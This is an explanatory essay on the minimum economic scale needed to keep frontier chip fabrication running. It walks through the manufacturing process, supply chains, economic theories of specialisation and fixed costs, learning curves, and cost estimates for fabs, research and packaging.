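# How large an economy must be to keep frontier chip fabrication running

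## What does it take to make a frontier chip, and what does "keep running" mean?

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. The circuit consists mostly of transistors, which are tiny switches that pass or block a current. The most advanced chips hold many billions of them. Frontier chip fabrication is the mass production of chips on the most advanced processes in commercial use, which in late 2026 are roughly the 3 and 2 nanometre generations. Manufacturers use these processes to make the newest processors for training and running AI systems, and the main chips in expensive phones.

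Very few companies can make frontier chips. They depend on thousands of specialised suppliers and have very large fixed costs, which do not fall when a factory makes fewer chips. The industry therefore needs a big market, though it is far from obvious how big. A deep recession, a war, a split in world trade or a shrinking population could each leave it with fewer customers and workers, and at some point production would stop improving or stop altogether. Estimating where that point lies requires first knowing what making these chips involves and what counts as keeping production running.

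### One processor, from design to rack

Rubin is an AI processor that the American company NVIDIA began shipping in volume in the second half of 2026. NVIDIA designs chips but owns no chip factories. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC (the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) and Samsung as suppliers of the silicon, along with three memory makers and several contractors for assembly and testing.

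Designers lay out the circuit in specialised software, following rules that the manufacturer sets for each process. TSMC works with 13 companies that sell this software and 37 that license ready-made blocks of circuitry. NVIDIA's Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, called dies, each as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The design then goes to TSMC, which makes the dies on its 3 nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

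Production starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres (12 inches) across. TSMC buys its wafers from five main suppliers and builds the chips on them layer by layer. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an introduction for the Dutch machine maker ASML, describes the cycle. First, a machine deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. The wafer then gets a coat of photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical from companies such as JSR and Fujifilm. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate carrying that layer's pattern, and its optics shrink the pattern onto the resist. With the usual kind of resist, light makes the exposed areas easier to dissolve, and a chemical bath washes them away. An etching machine, from a company such as Lam Research, then removes the film that the resist no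 longer covers. Some layers also need ion implantation, in which a beam of charged atoms changes how well parts of the silicon conduct.

Factories repeat these steps hundreds of times, first to make the transistors and then to make the metal wiring that connects them, according to *How are microchips made?* by the Belgian research institute imec. Li writes that the whole process has thousands of steps and takes more than three months.

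Lithography determines how small a chip's features can be. ASML's *lithography principles* describes the company's machine as a projection system that prints one copy of the pattern, shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next. Finer patterns need light of shorter wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and steers the light with mirrors, because lenses would absorb it. Only ASML sells EUV machines. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, a survey of the world's chip factories, a factory needs EUV to make chips of the 5 nanometre generation or smaller.

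Once the wafer is complete, technicians test each die with fine electrical probes, and a diamond saw cuts the dies apart. The dies that pass still lack memory. Each Rubin processor carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). A stack is a pile of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed beside the processor so that data travels only a very short distance. NVIDIA's chief executive confirmed in a speech that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all supply this memory for Rubin (The Investor, 2026).

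Memory makers run their own factories, with their own version of the deposition, lithography and etching cycle. A factory that makes logic chips, which do the computing, cannot easily replace one that makes memory. The OECD counted 48 factories able to make advanced logic chips, and 96 percent of them made nothing else. Of the 79 that could make standard memory, more than 88 percent made only that. So one AI processor needs at least two kinds of advanced factory, and a shortage in either delays the finished product.

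Packaging joins the parts. TSMC's method, called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), mounts the two processor dies and the memory stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring, and then fixes the interposer to a substrate, a small board that carries signals and power in and out. The substrates come from other firms, including Kinsus in Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea, with which NVIDIA signed new supply agreements in November 2026. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*, a fuller version of the same announcement, also names the packaging companies Amkor, which is expanding in Arizona and South Korea, and SPIL, whose new lines in Taiwan will make interposers as well as assemble and test. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn) and Wistron then build the processors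 into racks of 72.

### Fabs, nodes, wafers and yield

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A foundry is a company, such as TSMC, that makes chips for other companies to sell under their own names. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Unlike TSMC, Intel and Samsung also make chips they design themselves.

A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named with a length in nanometres, such as "3 nanometre". These lengths once had some relation to the size of the features on the chip. That relation broke down below about 14 nanometres, where, as the OECD explains, progress came more from new transistor shapes and the labels became partly a marketing decision. Mature nodes, typically 28 nanometres and above, still account for most chips by number.

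The usual measure of a fab's size is wafer starts per month, the largest number of wafers it can process in a month. Because fabs use wafers of different sizes, the OECD converts them all to 8-inch equivalents. A 12-inch wafer counts as 2.25 because it has 2.25 times the area. The measure does not account for how many chips fit on a wafer or how many of them work.

The share that work is the yield, and it depends heavily on the size of the die. Suppose that defects fall on the wafer at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, and that a single defect ruins a die. A die of area *A* then escapes with probability e^(−*AD*). Take *D* as 0.1, a round figure for illustration. A phone-sized die of 1 square centimetre works about 90 percent of the time. Each Rubin die measures around 8 square centimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026), and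 at the same defect rate only about 45 percent would work. Roughly 65 dies of that size fit on a 12-inch wafer, so the wafer would give 29 good ones, enough for 14 processors. (Chip companies do better than this in practice, since they can switch off a damaged block and sell the rest.)

By early December 2026, NVIDIA was shipping over 1,000 Rubin racks a month, by 박's account, or about 72,000 processors. At 14 processors per wafer, that takes some 5,000 wafers a month. The average fab for advanced logic can start the equivalent of 32,000 12-inch wafers a month, according to the OECD. On these assumptions, the Rubin processors would take up about a sixth of one fab's capacity. This rough estimate leaves out the other chips in the rack, and NVIDIA was still increasing its output, but the number of wafers is modest even so. Most of the difficulty lies in setting up the apparatus needed to produce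 the first good wafer, and that apparatus is much the same whether the fab makes 5,000 wafers a month or 30,000.

### Operate, renew, advance

Keeping frontier fabrication running can mean three things. The least demanding is to *operate*, which means continuing to make chips in existing fabs. To *renew* is to replace equipment as it wears out and staff as they retire, so that production continues indefinitely at the same level. To *advance* is to develop new nodes.

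A hypothetical fab has 20 EUV machines, each of which lasts 20 years. To operate, it needs no new machines, but it does need electricity, very pure water, wafers, gases, chemicals, spare parts and several thousand trained people. If its owners have stockpiled spare parts, it could run for years after the last equipment maker closed. But some supplies, such as photoresist, spoil in storage, so even this level of operation requires a working chemical industry somewhere.

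To renew, the same fab must buy one EUV machine a year, an order too small to sustain the machine's maker. The maker needs an assembly hall, engineers who know how to align the optics, and suppliers of mirrors and lasers who have no other customer for those parts. Nearly all of this costs as much for one machine a year as for several, so unless many other fabs are also buying, the one machine has to cover the cost of the whole organisation. The same problem arises for every other kind of machine in the fab. It also arises for people, because much of their skill is tacit knowledge, which experienced teams have never fully written down and lose if they build nothing for ten years.

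Developing a new process costs even more, and companies across the supply chain have to spend at the same time. TSMC spent about NT$246 billion (roughly US$8 billion) on research and development in 2025, or 6.5 percent of its revenue. That year it began volume production of its 2 nanometre process and was already developing two successors, A16 and A14. Its budget covers only its own share of the work. A new node also needs compatible design software, better masks, new materials and eventually a new generation of EUV machine, for which TSMC has begun to develop its process. Other companies fund much of this work, expecting to recover the money through sales. If one of them drops out, the others' spending may be of little use.

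TSMC's product list shows how far apart the first and last of these levels can be. Its low-leakage 22 nanometre process entered its seventh year of volume production in 2025, and the company still supplies design files for processes as old as 500 nanometres. Old nodes apparently keep earning money long after research has moved elsewhere. But this is weaker evidence than it seems that a fab can survive on its own, because those lines run inside a growing company whose suppliers are still in business and still support them. They show that production can continue without further research on the node, but not that it could continue without the equipment makers.

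The levels also depend on one another. Equipment makers earn much of their income from fabs that are expanding or moving to a new node. If advance stopped, the makers would lose those orders and might fail, even if fabs still wanted a few machines a year. Renewal depends on these companies, so a world that could afford to renew but not to advance may be less stable than it appears. How much less depends on whether customers would pay far higher prices for replacement machines, or governments would pay to keep the makers in business. The difference between the levels is large for AI. A world that could only operate its fabs would still add new processors each year, but they would be no better than the previous year's.

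### The nation and the network

Taiwan has about 23 million people and makes most of the world's frontier logic chips. TSMC makes its 2 nanometre chips there, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. According to OECD data, fabs in Taiwan can start 1.55 million wafers of advanced logic a month in 8-inch equivalents, compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. These figures understate Taiwan's lead at the frontier, because the OECD counts everything below 20 nanometres as advanced.

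Taiwan, with 23 million people, has a large enough economy to host the fabs, but it relies on other economies to keep them running. The EUV machines come from the Netherlands, much of the memory from South Korea, and a good part of the demand from the United States, where NVIDIA and other chip designers have their headquarters. NVIDIA (2026) counted hundreds of partners involved in making the Rubin systems, 150 of them in Taiwan, with more than 350 factories across 30 countries. That count covers whole racks, including cabinets and cooling, so it overstates what the processor alone requires. But it also leaves out the partners' own suppliers, who probably outnumber the partners.

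The size of the economy can therefore mean the economy of the country where the fabs stand or that of the trading network it belongs to, which includes everyone who buys the chips, sells the machines and materials, or trains the engineers. Keeping the fabs running depends on the size of the network. Taiwan could lose a tenth of its population and still make chips if the network held, but if the network broke, it could stop within months without losing anyone. Today's world economy is large enough to sustain frontier fabrication, but the minimum should be lower because many people in that economy neither buy frontier chips nor help to make them.

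### The four quantities

Operating, renewing and advancing each require estimates of spending, suppliers and people. Spending here mainly means the break-even market, which is the least that customers must spend each year to cover the costs of the whole production chain. The supplier estimates cover both the number of companies in the chain and the number that are irreplaceable. The estimates of people include the workers and the much larger population that a country or bloc needs to produce enough workers with the right training.

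Estimates of the minimum size most often leave out time. An economy can fall below the minimum for a year or two without permanent loss, as long as stocks last and teams stay together. But if a link in the supply chain breaks, recovery is slow. In agreements from November 2026, Kinsus planned to have its added substrate capacity ready in the third quarter of 2028, and SPIL its packaging capacity by mid-2029, according to TechPowerUp. Both companies already knew how to make the product, and SPIL had billions of dollars in funding from its customer. A newcomer trying to replace a bankrupt supplier during a slump would have neither advantage.

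## Why should the size of an economy matter at all?

Economists expect chipmaking to be harder to scale down than an industry like baking. If a town loses half its people, its bakers can make half as many loaves at roughly the same cost per loaf. Economists have two main reasons for expecting chips to be different. Specialists need enough customers to keep them busy, and chipmakers need enough sales to cover their fixed costs.

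### Specialists need customers

The first reason is that the size of a market limits how far workers can specialise, as Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in the chapter *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (online at Econlib). In Smith's example, a full-time nail maker produces 1,000 nails a day, or 300,000 in a 300-day working year, but in the remote Highlands of Scotland he could not sell even one day's output in a year. The Highlands therefore had no nail makers, and a country smith did every kind of ironwork.

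Smith's market included everyone a seller could reach, however far away. Six or eight men with a ship could move as much cargo between London and Edinburgh as 100 men with 50 wagons and 400 horses, so towns on the water had larger markets and specialised sooner. He also saw that a country trading along a river depends on whoever holds the land downstream, which he thought made the Danube much less useful to Bavaria, Austria and Hungary. A foundry in Taiwan that sells to American designers also has a large market, but its access to that market similarly depends on other countries.

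Young (1928), in *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress*, extended the argument from workers to machines. It would be wasteful to make a hammer to drive a single nail, or to fill a factory with special tools to build a hundred cars. Henry Ford's methods would have lost money even at an output that many other car makers considered large. The same reasoning applies to the machines that make the tools. In chipmaking, it applies to the foundry, to the maker of its lithography machines, and to the maker of the mirrors inside those machines.

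Young measured a market by its buying power rather than its area or population. Buying power comes from production, so growth in one industry creates customers for others. Young was writing about expansion, but a shrinking industry presumably also leaves others with fewer customers.

In *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (1951), the American economist George Stigler describes a firm as a bundle of functions, such as making parts, storing materials and selling the product. Some of these functions cost less per unit as volume grows. While an industry is small, there is too little demand to support a specialist in such a function, so each firm performs it for itself at high cost. Once the industry is large enough, a specialist takes it over for all the firms. The specialist starts as a monopolist but cannot charge more than its customers would spend doing the work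 themselves. Further growth brings in competitors. In a declining industry, the specialists lose their business and the surviving firms have to take the functions back.

Stigler's main example was cotton. The early mills built their own machinery, and machine making later became a separate industry. When the cotton market declined in the 1920s, the machinery firms branched out into paper machinery, oil burners and refrigerators. Stigler also reported that the share of listed American manufacturing companies in which one plant supplied another fell from 13 percent in 1919 to 10 percent in 1937, though he admitted that the data were not conclusive. *Market size and vertical integration* (Elberfeld 2002) confirmed his argument in a formal model where firms compete and can enter freely. But *Entry and Vertical Disintegration* (de Fontenay and Hogendorn 2005) showed that coordination failures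 can keep specialists from splitting off even when everyone would gain.

A foundry that lost ASML would have no comparable fallback to the workshop that a cotton mill could return to if it lost its machine supplier. The foundry could buy ASML and keep it open at a loss, but someone would still have to pay the optical engineers. A cruder option would be to use an older kind of lithography and give up the most advanced nodes.

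Stigler also warned that small economies could copy a large one's current methods but not its ability to improve them, because they would lack the narrow specialists who improve materials and products, and the schools to train them. Such an economy might be able to run its fabs but not advance their technology. He quoted Benjamin Franklin on how hard it is to move an industry abroad. A single worker is "lost without his fellows", and a complete team is hard to assemble and soon breaks up through death and desertion.

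### When coordination is the real limit

*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994; first published in 1992) disputes how often market size limits specialization. In its model, a team of *n* people divides up the tasks needed to make a product. Each person's output rises with *n* because everyone concentrates on a narrower task. Coordination costs also rise, because people shirk, hold out for a larger share or pass on wrong information. At the best team size, an extra member adds as much to coordination costs as to output.

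Suppose each person in a team of *n* produces 10√*n* and loses *n* to coordination. Net output per person is greatest at *n* = 25, where each person produces 50 and loses 25. A market of 1,000 people holds 40 such teams and could lose half its population without making anyone less productive, so market size matters only if fewer than 25 people are left.

If better technology doubles the gain from specialization, to 20√*n*, the best team has 100 members. A market of 50 people, which was ample for the old technology, is too small to get the most out of the new one. Becker and Murphy meant their model to explain why specialization grows with knowledge, but it also implies that an economy big enough for one generation of technology may be too small for a later one. And if war or mistrust makes coordination harder, specialization can decline even if the population stays the same.

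As evidence, Becker and Murphy pointed out that any large city has many paediatricians with much the same skills. If market size were what limited specialization, each would have their own specialty. They also asked why the pin factories of Smith's day had not merged and divided the work further. They conceded that such cases could have other explanations, such as each factory serving a separate local market.

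Their test gives mixed results for chips. Several competing firms make wafers, and several make high-bandwidth memory, so each market can support more than one firm with similar skills. Market size is a more plausible constraint for EUV machines, where ASML has no rival, although a sole supplier's position may also result from patents or a long head start.

They also objected to Stigler on a point that matters for small suppliers. When a function is too small to support a firm of its own, the firms that need it do not each have to perform it themselves. One company can be the only provider and still compete with others in the rest of its business. Fujifilm, for example, sells photoresist alongside many unrelated products. Such a supplier can survive a fall in chip sales that would ruin a company with nothing else to sell.

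### The smallest income that can pay the fixed costs

Fixed costs lead to a simple threshold. Suppose that a production chain has a fixed cost of *F* a year. Out of each dollar of sales, a fraction *m* remains after variable costs, the ones that rise and fall with output, such as chemicals and electricity. The economy has a yearly income of *Y* and spends a share *s* of it on the product. Sales are then *s* × *Y*, and the chain covers its costs if

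*m* × *s* × *Y* ≥ *F*, or *Y* ≥ *F* / (*m* × *s*).

Take some invented numbers. The fixed cost is $100 billion a year, half of each sales dollar remains after variable costs, and people spend 1 percent of their income on the product. The break-even market is *F*/*m*, or $200 billion. The smallest income that supports it is 100 times as much, or $20 trillion. An economy of $15 trillion would spend only $150 billion, which leaves $75 billion towards a fixed cost of $100 billion. (The real costs are a separate and harder matter.)

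But the share *s* can change. If people spent 2 percent of their income on the product, an economy of $10 trillion would be enough, and at 5 percent the minimum would fall to $4 trillion. Wars have often caused such shifts, because governments can tax and borrow to buy what they consider essential. A government can also pay part of the fixed cost directly, which lowers the *F* that customers must cover.

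Peacetime governments already do some of this. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) puts South Korea's semiconductor policies between 2010 and 2022 at $51 for every $1,000 of the country's average annual GDP, and China's at $42. Spread over 13 years, that is 0.3 to 0.4 percent of GDP a year. Much of the Korean money was a single package announced in 2021, so the average is a poor guide to what the country spent in a typical year.

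The chain's fixed cost stays the same when the share *s* rises. That cost takes 0.5 percent of income in the $20 trillion economy. In the $4 trillion economy it takes 2.5 percent, and the engineers and materials this pays for are no longer available for hospitals or housing. How far *s* can rise therefore depends partly on politics.

Producers might instead try to raise *m* by charging more. How much more they can charge depends on how easily customers can switch to alternatives. Goldberg and colleagues estimated that when the price of one chip technology rises by 1 percent and other prices stay the same, buyers order about 7 percent less of it. If buyers responded that strongly, raising prices would reduce revenue. But the estimate is imprecise and is based on orders from 2004 to 2019. AI companies competing for the newest processors may be much less sensitive to price.

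### When every link is needed

A real supply chain has many companies, each with its own fixed costs. Because they can't pool their money, each company has to survive on its own revenue, so the chain's total revenue isn't all that matters.

If the $100 billion of fixed costs in the example is divided among three links in the supply chain, the costs might be as follows: $60 billion for a foundry, $30 billion for a machine maker and $10 billion for a chemical supplier. At an income of $20 trillion, customers provide exactly enough to cover all three. But if bargaining gives the foundry $65 billion, the machine maker $30 billion and the chemical supplier only $5 billion, the supplier fails, and the other two soon have nothing to sell. If their shares of the money stayed the same, the economy would have to double to $40 trillion before the supplier could cover its costs.

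A well-informed foundry would give up its extra $5 billion, because it would be better off doing so. NVIDIA's funding for its packaging supplier SPIL shows that customers pay for capacity at other companies when they need it. The danger is greater with obscure suppliers several steps back in the supply chain, because their final customers may not notice their troubles in time.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, provides the standard model of production in which one failure ruins the rest. He named it after the rubber seal whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. A product requires *n* tasks, and the quality of each, *q*, is the share of the product's value that survives that task. Output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together:

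output ∝ *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

With 100 tasks at 99 percent quality, about 37 percent of the value remains. With 1,000 tasks at the same quality, almost none remains, and keeping 37 percent would require 99.9 percent quality on each task. Chipmaking closely resembles this case because it takes thousands of steps. Extra quantity also cannot make up for poor quality, just as two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

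Kremer considered what happens if quality halves in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75 percent, and so does the reward for being good at any of the other tasks, which gives everyone else less reason to train. Poor work in a couple of tasks can therefore lower the quality of a whole industry over time.

Firms can sometimes get around a weak link by importing what they need, which is why Kremer thought trade restrictions could do far more damage than standard calculations imply. When McDonald's could neither buy good enough beef in Russia nor import it, the company arranged its own production. Making its own inputs secures a firm's supply but exposes it to failures along a longer chain.

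His model has no fixed costs, and firms can copy the production process as often as they like, so the model alone implies no minimum size for an economy. Size matters mainly because a larger population makes it easier for highly skilled workers to find equally skilled colleagues, which raises the value of their skills. Combined with fixed costs, though, the model makes the threshold more severe, since losing one link reduces output by far more than that link's share of spending.

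Firms in the model also choose how complicated a product to make, and they choose simpler ones where average quality is lower. A chip industry in trouble might therefore return to older nodes before it stopped altogether. Kremer cautioned that the number of tasks is not the number of workers or firms, because having one worker fit the bolt and another the nut does not create a new way to fail. A count of suppliers therefore does not measure how fragile a supply chain is.

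### Learning by doing

Producers also get better with practice, which economists call learning by doing. They usually measure it by how much unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. In chipmaking, most of the improvement comes from yield, the share of chips that work. Early in a product's life as many as 90 percent of the chips may be faulty, and with experience that share can fall below 10 percent.

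For years the usual estimate was that chip costs fell by 28 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) traced this number to yearly industry averages from 1964 to 1975, which were not adjusted for anything else that might have lowered prices. Irwin and Klenow instead used quarterly shipments by individual firms for seven generations of DRAM memory, from 1974 to 1992, and found that costs fell by an average of 20 percent per doubling. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip as from a competitor making one, and a foreign competitor's output helped as much as a domestic one's. Experience with one generation of memory did little to lower the cost of the next, and the effect was marginally significant in only two of the seven.

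If costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, a producer with half the output of another has costs 25 percent higher, and one with a tenth has costs about 2.1 times as high. A small economy would therefore pay much more for each chip even if it could afford the fixed costs. But the penalty grows smoothly as output shrinks, so learning alone does not create a point at which production has to stop.

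Goldberg and colleagues brought the evidence closer to the present and to logic chips. They used 17,089 survey responses from chip designers that buy from foundries. The orders made up about a fifth of all wafers produced for such companies worldwide, and memory was not among them. The survey recorded prices, quantities and the country of the foundry, but not its costs. The economists therefore inferred costs from prices, using a model of how foundries compete. Cost in the model depends on wages, the complexity of the chip and the foundry's experience, *H*, roughly as follows:

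*H* = own output of this technology + *α* × own output of other technologies + *μ* × other countries' output of this technology

The estimated learning rate depends heavily on what counts as experience. Counting only a foundry's own output of the same technology gave a rate of 4.5 percent. Adding its other technologies raised the rate to 12.4 percent, and adding foreign output raised it to 22.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.4 to 27.9. The estimates of *α* and *μ* were 0.18 and 0.14. A foundry thus learns about seven times as much from one more wafer made at home as from one made abroad. But foreign output is often more than seven times as large as domestic output, so it probably contributes more to learning in total.

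The evidence for learning across borders comes from latecomers' prices. Chinese foundries entered the 90 nanometre market at prices well below those of the Taiwanese and Japanese pioneers, and latecomers in other countries and technologies did the same. Goldberg and colleagues attribute part of this to knowledge that latecomers gained through shared customers and machine suppliers, but they could not rule out that China subsidised the first years of production. Better machines would also show up as foreign learning in their model, even if no foundry had learned anything from another.

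If the estimate is about right, splitting the world into blocs would be expensive. For example, if a foundry has made 100 units of a new technology and foundries abroad have made 1,000, its experience is equivalent to about 100 + 0.14 × 1,000, or 240 units. If it had developed the technology in isolation, it would have only 100 units of experience, and with the estimated learning curve its costs would be some 37 percent higher. An isolated bloc would also have to pay its own fixed costs.

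Learning works partly like a fixed cost, because firms lose money early to gain experience. Goldberg and colleagues calculated that Taiwan's foundries would typically have charged 9 percent more if they had ignored how present output affects future costs. Only a producer that expects large sales later has reason to charge less now.

Fabs do not learn automatically by producing more. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that the gains come from deliberate efforts to improve yield, and that some of the knowledge is lost when a company moves a process away from where it was developed. A small producer with plenty of good engineers might therefore learn more per wafer than the averages imply. The averages may also be too high. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another analysis of DRAM data, found weaker learning after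 accounting for firms making several products at once.

### Sharp or gradual, fixed or chosen?

The formula *F*/(*m* × *s*) makes the threshold look sharp, with full production above it and none below. In a real industry, production could decline more gradually as sales fall, because spending shares can rise, large companies can support unprofitable suppliers, and fabs can move back to older nodes. The drop would be more abrupt if the industry relied on a supplier with no substitute and no other customers.

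Chipmakers can also adjust by developing new nodes less often. If a node costs $100 billion to develop, the yearly cost is $50 billion with a new node every two years and $25 billion with one every four. The saving would be smaller in practice, because companies have to keep paying their development teams or lose them. Young also observed that the next step forward often has a high initial cost and has to wait until enough prospective benefits have built up. Progress might then come in larger, less frequent jumps, and during the long gaps an observer could not tell whether it had paused or stopped permanently.

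A deeper difficulty is that *F* may itself depend on the size of the market. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton distinguished two kinds of sunk cost, or money that a firm cannot recover once spent. Technology sets some of these costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Others are endogenous, meaning that firms choose them. The usual examples are research and advertising, on which a firm may spend more to take customers from its competitors. A larger market offers more revenue to win, so firms spend more on them.

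Suppose that chip companies always spend half their revenue on fixed costs, with *m* at one half and *s* at 1 percent as before. In an economy of $20 trillion, they spend $100 billion on fixed costs, and the formula gives a minimum income of $20 trillion. If the economy doubles, they spend $200 billion, and the formula gives a minimum of $40 trillion. The economy appears to be barely large enough each time, so we can't use the calculation to find out how small it could have been.

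Some of the costs of making frontier chips are unavoidable, and others result from companies' choices. Every frontier chipmaker needs the organisation that builds EUV machines, but companies choose how fast to introduce new nodes and whether several of them should develop the same thing at once. They would probably choose differently in a smaller market, so the industry now spends more than it needs to survive, though the accounts alone are not enough to work out how much more.

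## How much must customers spend to pay for frontier fabrication?

A bottom-up estimate starts with a single fab and adds only the research, memory and packaging that its customers need, so it can leave out much of chipmakers' discretionary spending.

### One fab

The consulting firm IBS estimated that a 2 nanometre fab able to start 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion, $8 billion more than a 3 nanometre fab. Morphy's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* also reports IBS's forecast that customers such as Apple would pay TSMC about $30,000 per wafer. At that price, a fab of this size running at full capacity would make 600,000 wafers a year and sell them for about $18 billion.

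The wafer price is less certain than the cost of the fab, because TSMC does not publish prices. It is more than four times TSMC's average revenue per wafer, though older nodes lower that average. TSMC shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* puts its revenue from them at about $104 billion, or $6,900 each. Bajarin's *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026) supports the fab cost, using a separate model to estimate $28 to 30 billion for the same capacity.

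The fab's largest cost is depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the price of a long-lived asset over its life. TSMC depreciates most of its machines over five years. If the same period applies to the whole fab, including the building, depreciation is $5.6 billion a year.

TSMC's 2025 accounts give a rough idea of running costs. Production cost NT$1,528 billion, of which depreciation made up as much as NT$680 billion. The rest, about 22 percent of revenue, paid for wages, power, chemicals, blank wafers and repairs. The same share of the model fab's revenue is $4 billion. This estimate assumes that half of that is fixed and half varies with output. Administration and marketing cost TSMC another 2.6 percent of revenue, which adds $0.5 billion to the model fab's fixed costs.

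The fab's fixed costs are then $8.1 billion a year. Each wafer sells for $30,000 and uses about $3,300 of materials, power and other variable inputs, so a year's output at full capacity contributes $16 billion towards the fixed costs. The fab breaks even at 8.1 / 16, or about 51 percent, of capacity.

TSMC's profits suggest that these assumptions are cautious. At full output the model fab has a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 47 percent, while TSMC's was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Nordqvist 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Much of the gap probably comes from older fabs that TSMC has already written off but still uses. Its 3 nanometre process was due to be written off in late 2026 (techsoda, *TSMC Q1 Earnings*). If the model fab spread its $28 billion over ten years instead of five, its margin would be 62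 percent.

The figures so far exclude research. If a company with one fab had a research budget like TSMC's, about $8 billion a year, its fixed costs would double to $16.1 billion, and the fab would have to run at full capacity to break even. Spreading the research cost over three fabs would lower the break-even point to 67 percent utilization, and ten fabs would lower it to 56 percent. No chipmaker can count on running at full capacity. Even in 2025, a boom year, TSMC used at most 88 percent of its capacity of more than 17 million wafers. At that rate, a company with TSMC's research budget would need at least two fabs to break even.

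### The research behind the machines

A frontier fab also relies on research by its suppliers. ASML spent about $5 billion on research and development. Among the companies whose machines deposit and etch the layers of a chip, Applied Materials spent $3.5 billion, Lam Research $2 billion and Tokyo Electron $1.6 billion. KLA, which makes inspection machines, spent $1.4 billion. Synopsys and Cadence, the largest sellers of chip-design software, spent about $4 billion between them. The memory makers SK hynix and Micron each spent nearly $4 billion. These figures are rounded from company accounts for financial years ending in 2024 or 2025.

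Together with TSMC's budget, and counting only one memory maker, these come to about $30 billion a year. This total double-counts around $0.4 billion a year for one fab, because part of the fab's $28 billion price already pays for the machine makers' research. It also leaves out research by the makers of mirrors, lasers, photoresist and masks, which probably costs more than the overlap.

Dozens of fabs share this bill today. The table shows how the cost of a wafer changes if fewer fabs share the bill, assuming each runs at full capacity and costs $10.1 billion a year to own and operate.

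| Fabs of 50,000 wafers a month | Research per wafer | Total cost per wafer | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $66,800 | $40 billion |
| 2 | $25,000 | $41,800 | $50 billion |
| 5 | $10,000 | $26,800 | $81 billion |
| 10 | $5,000 | $21,800 | $131 billion |
| 20 | $2,500 | $19,300 | $232 billion |

Four full fabs would bring in enough to pay for everything at $30,000 a wafer, but a single fab would have to charge more than twice as much. A wafer yields about 14 processors the size of NVIDIA's Rubin, so the silicon in each would cost $4,800 instead of $2,100. Buyers of AI processors, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars, could pay the difference, but makers of cheap phones could not.

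Getting the money to the right companies would be harder. A world with one logic fab and one memory fab, each replaced every five years, would buy perhaps $7 billion of machines a year. Bajarin expected sales of chipmaking equipment to reach $125 to 145 billion in 2026, so the machine makers would lose about 95 percent of their sales. The five large ones spend about twice the remaining $7 billion on research alone, and they would need much higher prices or outside support to survive.

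### The break-even market

The smallest complete chain also needs memory and packaging. Public estimates for a memory fab are less precise, so we assume it costs $20 billion to build and $3 billion a year to run. In January 2026, TSMC planned to put 70 to 80 percent of the year's capital spending into leading-edge capacity and 10 to 20 percent into advanced packaging (Taipei Times, 2026). At the same ratio, a $28 billion fab needs $5 billion to $6 billion of packaging lines, which might cost $1 billion a year to run. Investors also want a return. At any time, about half the money invested in these plants is still unrecovered, and an 8 percent annual return on that half is roughly $2 billion.

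The central case assumes one fab of each kind, written off over five years, and today's research budgets. In the lean case, the plants last ten years and companies halve their research spending by developing new nodes less often. The generous case assumes four times as many plants and two rival companies at every stage that needs heavy research.

| Yearly cost, $ billion | Lean | Central | Generous |
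|---|---|---|---|
| Logic fabs | 7 | 10 | 40 |
| Memory fabs | 5 | 7 | 28 |
| Packaging | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Research | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Return to investors | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | about 30 | about 50 | about 145 |

Research spending affects these totals most. Halving it takes $15 billion off the central case, while doubling the life of the plants saves about $5 billion and doubling every running cost adds less than $9 billion. Research spending is also the cost that companies can choose most freely. TSMC's research budget rose by 21 percent in 2025 and by another 20 percent in the first half of 2026, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Revenue grew faster, so research took a smaller share of sales even as the amount rose. This is roughly what John Sutton's theory of chosen costs predicts.

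How long a plant lasts depends on how many of its machines the company can reuse at the next node. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's 3 nanometre process reuses 85 to 90 percent of the tools from 5 nanometre. If every transition allowed that much reuse, replacing the whole fab every five years would be wasteful, and the lean case would be more accurate. But Bajarin found that reuse is falling sharply at the newest nodes, because they use a new transistor shape and deliver power through the back of the chip.

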